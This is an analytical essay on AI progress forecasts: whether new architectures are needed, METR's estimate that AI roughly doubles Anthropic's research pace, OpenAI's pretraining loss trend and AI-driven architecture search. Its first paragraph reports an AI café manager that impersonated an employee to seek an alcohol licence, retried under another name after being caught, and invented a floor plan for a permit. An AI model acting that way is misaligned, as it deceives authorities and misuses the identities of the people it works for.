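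Andon Labs, the company behind the café and the shop, gave AI managers control of almost everything. At the café, an AI called Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold more than $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. But it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. It made up a floor plan for an outdoor seating application. It impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being caught, tried again under another employee's name.

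The mistakes are better evidence than the losses of whether AI can run a business. A competent manager would have avoided most of the mistakes, but opening a café costs money and many new cafés run by people also fail. In the shop, the AI handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning. Models had a similar weakness on Vending-Bench 2, where they rarely paused to work out how to maximise profit.

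Results on Vending-Bench 2 had still risen from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. At that pace, models would reach $60,000 in about nine more months, in the spring of 2027. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because some newer models earn less after training that makes them less willing to use ruthless tactics. A simulation is also much easier to train on than a real business, so a model might reach $60,000 and still lose money in San Francisco.

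The 3% on AA-Briefcase may make the models look worse than they are. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently. It will meet all 20 in only 3% of tasks, although it does most of the work correctly. An employer might still find such a model useful, but somebody would have to find and fix the three or so mistakes in each task.

### Architecture or training

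This record has two main interpretations. One is that the critics underestimated the architecture, and that models will gain the remaining abilities as they gained the others. The other is that training on tasks with checkable answers produces only abilities at such tasks, so success at code and proofs is weak evidence that a model could run a café.

The second reading predates the proofs of autumn 2026. In January, Wiblin described the failure to spread beyond mathematics and code, and Narayanan and Kapoor had named programming as a favourable case in 2024. People who held this view had reason to expect fast progress in the fields where it came. They also had reason to expect slower progress at open-ended work, which is roughly what the July tests showed.

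GDPval fits that reading less well. Its tasks come from professions such as property sales and financial advice, where a program can't simply mark an answer right or wrong. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals on about 40% of tasks. Less than a year later, the best models won nearly all the comparisons. AI graders judged the later comparisons, and a human panel might have been less generous, but the improvement suggests that a clear description of the job may matter more than an automatic check. The café and the shop have neither, since the AI has to decide for itself what needs doing and may wait months to learn whether it chose well.

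Companies' spending gives the second reading some support. Patel pointed out in December 2025 that they were paying for training environments in which models practised using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that companies would not need to teach so many skills in advance if they expected models to learn on the job soon. But this is weaker evidence than he suggests because, as he acknowledges, a company can teach a common skill once and give it to every copy of a model. That would make sense even if each copy could learn for itself.

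A direct test would compare how fast models improve at messy work and at clean work. Wiblin knows of no evaluation that can do this, because nobody has a common scale for the two. He would change his mind if the shops run by Andon Labs' models began to make a profit in competition with human managers. That result would be most informative if the models had received no special training in running shops.

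Both readings depend on the architecture having stayed much the same, which is partly an inference because the leading companies seldom publish their designs. Wiblin said only that he could see no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning. The public evidence points towards training. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the gain from data came from better filtering and better text written by models. Their study can't rule out an unpublished design in Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-6, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

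If such a design exists, the critics who asked for a new architecture were right that one was needed, but its discovery would not support the long wait that some of them expected. A company would have found the design, scaled it up and put it into a widely used product within a few years at most, and outsiders would have noticed only that the models had improved.

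## Whether AI will find the next architecture itself

If AI takes over AI research, the date of AGI may depend much less on what language models lack. Suppose two inventions are missing and that, at the pace of recent years, people would need eight years, until the end of 2034, to make them. If people keep that pace for two years and AI then makes the search ten times as fast, the remaining six years of work take about seven months, and both inventions exist by the middle of 2029. Someone who thinks transformers are a dead end could then give almost the same date as someone who thinks they are enough. Kokotajlo and Patel already reason roughly like this. But if AI only doubles the pace, the inventions take until the end of 2031, and the two camps' dates remain years apart.

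### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal records of test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

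The team measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "about twice" for well-specified tasks and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

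METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human help, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". This finding matters more than the doubling for whether AI will invent a new architecture.

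Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the public version of a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR derived a figure of 1.97 from the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it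 plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The faster scores have other possible explanations. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist therefore suspects, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that METR measured Anthropic getting the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If AI had caused a second acceleration, the industry's best models should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. METR's figure falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers, which fits this explanation, but METR suggests instead that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

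The size of the Mythos models could also explain part of the rise. In July, Wiblin thought Anthropic had trained a much bigger model than usual, because progress seemed to return to its old rate afterwards. The unreleased models in METR's data make a single jump hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

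These explanations lead to very different forecasts. There is no reason to expect a late gain from reinforcement learning to happen again, whereas a gain from AI labour should grow as the models improve. METR may have seen evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, but the published graph does not.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later that month OpenAI published measurements that bear more directly on architecture. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text, and released OpenAI's results for 13 base models since GPT-3.5 to start the comparison. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. These models were pretrained without later reinforcement learning, so nostalgebraist's explanation cannot account for a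 change in these results.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce the major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate. A scaling law with a fixed exponent predicts that the decline will slow, because each tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the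 one before.

OpenAI has not said how much of the fall came from bigger training runs, better data, better training methods or a new network design. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a fairly dull explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply all that research together and use the computing power it previously couldn't. On this account, people did most of the work, and the steep line will flatten once OpenAI has caught up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that any more exciting theory has to explain the record better.

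The faster fall in loss has also not produced an equally sudden rise in general ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a METR note from 5 December on why two capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Pachocki thinks that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Since he puts it in the future, he presumably doesn't credit the 2026 fall to AI systems doing research. The record shows that pretraining can improve much faster than it did before 2026, but not whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

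### When thinking is fast and experiments are slow

In July, Wiblin reviewed Anthropic's figures on AI's part in the company's research. Claude writes 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude succeeds at about 75% of hard, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months before.

An eightfold increase in code does not imply an eightfold increase in research, because some of it is code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and researchers also have to think, read, discuss and wait. Staff estimates of their own speed-up are also doubtful. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample and asked coarse questions, and because of how it framed them.

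Waiting for experiments sets a limit that no amount of coding can remove. Let w be the share of a research cycle that people spend waiting for training runs to finish, and suppose AI makes everything else s times as fast. The new pace, relative to the old one, is

pace = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If half the cycle is waiting, w is 0.5. As s grows, the second term approaches zero and the pace approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the speed of the research.

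For an eight-year wait, roughly the historical median for two missing breakthroughs, the formula gives these times:

| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Everything else 3x as fast | Everything else 10x as fast | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 years | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| 25% | 4 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

In the top row, the wait is still four years even with perfect AI researchers, and AI researchers three times as fast as people already achieve most of the possible saving. In the bottom row, the wait almost disappears. The eight years might also be split into three years to find one missing idea and five to scale it up, about as long as it took to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Doubling the pace of the search alone would then save only eighteen months.

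METR's result gives a hint about which row is right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computation. If computation grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to provide a share m of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/m times as fast to double the overall rate, which is 3 times if m is one half and 2.5 times if m is two thirds. Both figures are above the ceiling of 2 in the top row. So if AI caused the whole doubling, either waiting takes less than half of the cycle at Anthropic, or something has also made the experiments themselves more productive or more plentiful.

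Cotra assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally and can partly replace each other, rather than using a fixed ceiling. Progress in methods therefore grows with the square root of labour, and a twofold to threefold gain requires researchers to be 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. She writes that if the feedback compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

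The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, since METR has criticised this kind of self-report and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. Her calculation also assumes that the extra progress came from labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company whose researchers became three times as productive would also give them about three times as many chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, which is a separate budget from experiments.

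Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

progress in methods = labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Tripling both labour and research computation triples the pace, but tripling labour alone raises it only 1.8-fold. On this basis, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, splits the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, attributing 44 percentage points to AI and the other 36 to research computation. One employee METR interviewed described colleagues as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

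The division depends on how easily Anthropic can get more chips for research. If each doubling makes further computation 2.5 times as expensive, the company would add much less of it, and the full 80% should be credited to AI after all. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing what it proposes that companies disclose in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes how they allocate their computation and how much of their research AI performs.

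Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli accepts this but thinks it holds because Anthropic can keep moving chips into research. That works for a year or so, but it can't continue once research already has most of the chips, and the wait for a new architecture may well be longer.

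Harder problems may also offset part of the gain. A researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took a year in a machine-learning doctorate ten years ago would now take an afternoon. That is roughly a 365-fold improvement for those tasks, yet in Wiblin's account it has only kept the field moving at about the same speed. Better software libraries are not the same as an AI that can do the whole job, but anyone who expects a tenfold gain in labour to bring breakthroughs ten times as often still has to explain why this larger gain did not have a similar effect.

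### Choosing the right experiment

Better judgement could loosen the limit that experiments place on progress. If AI chooses experiments well enough to need half as many for each discovery, the waiting also halves, and the ceiling in the top row of the table rises from 2 to 4.

In a limited test of this, Anthropic collected cases in which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time. In cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only 20% of the time. Other AI models, which had access to each project's outcome, judged the suggestions. If those rates held everywhere, Claude would give the better advice in most cases only if the researchers were going wrong more than two thirds of the time. Claude already looks useful as a second opinion on a stalled project, but directing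 the research would require more than that.

Small differences in judgement add up when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a laboratory has eight proposals, can test only one, and picks it through three rounds of paired comparisons. Someone who is right 80% of the time in each comparison finds the best proposal 51% of the time. This falls to 22% at 60% accuracy and to 12.5% with random guessing.

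Judgement matters less when success can be measured as a number and each test takes little computation, because an AI can then try many ideas and keep whatever scores highest. An architecture's success can be measured this way, since anyone can train the network and check its loss. But a reliable test may take a lot of computation, because the designs that matter most may show their advantage only at large scale. One test at 10^22 operations uses as much computation as 100,000 tests at 10^17. AI can easily generate ideas for all the small tests, but this doesn't provide the computation needed for the large one.

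### Networks that AI has already designed

AI has been designing parts of neural networks for a decade. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to generate designs for another, rewarding it when a design performed well. The search found a replacement for the LSTM cell that lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 66.0 to 62.4 on the Penn Treebank. The following year, a human team at Google published the transformer, which does not use recurrence. The automated search could not have found the transformer because its designers had limited the search to recurrent units.

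Later searches started from the transformer. In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary program to alter a transformer's basic operations. The main changes it found were squaring the output of the non-linear function and adding to attention a small convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens. The resulting model, Primer, needed about a quarter of the training compute of an older transformer at 500 million parameters. People could copy both changes into their own models in a few lines of code.

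Language models have since taken over the job of proposing designs. In 2025, a group in China described ASI-Arch, in which AI agents suggested designs, wrote the code, ran the tests and studied the results. The agents worked on linear attention, which people had already devised by removing the exponential from attention. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 hours of processor time, the agents had produced 106 versions that the group considered improvements on the human-made design they started from. The gains were small, around a percentage point on standard tests, and the models had at most a few hundred million parameters.

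All three systems improved a design that people had given them, and none produced a gain close to the transformer's over the LSTM. Most of the evidence from inside the companies also concerns improving existing designs. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks while, as far as outsiders know, Anthropic was still training transformers. OpenAI's record could include an undisclosed new architecture, but nobody has shown that it does.

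How useful an AI that can only refine designs would be depends on where past progress came from. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes most gains in efficiency to the accumulation of many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If that is right, such an AI could still reproduce most of the past decade's progress, and do it faster. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the reverse for pretraining up to 2023, with the transformer providing most of the measured gain. If that pattern holds, an AI that can only refine designs would do little to bring about another breakthrough on that scale.

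AI may still be able to make the larger kind of discovery. *From AGI to ASI* also lists candidate refutations, by models at OpenAI and Anthropic, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain basic problem in logic must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Many computer scientists had built their work on that assumption. A proof checker can confirm such a result, whereas testing an architecture requires a training run. But architectures resemble the unit distance problem, where the model succeeded partly because so few people were trying. Companies leave most alternatives to the transformer alone because each would occupy good researchers for months with a poor chance of success. AI could test hundreds of these neglected ideas at small scale, including ones already published, while taking up little of the researchers' time. A person at the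 company should probably still decide which ideas deserve a large run, since Claude improved on the researchers' better decisions only 20% of the time.
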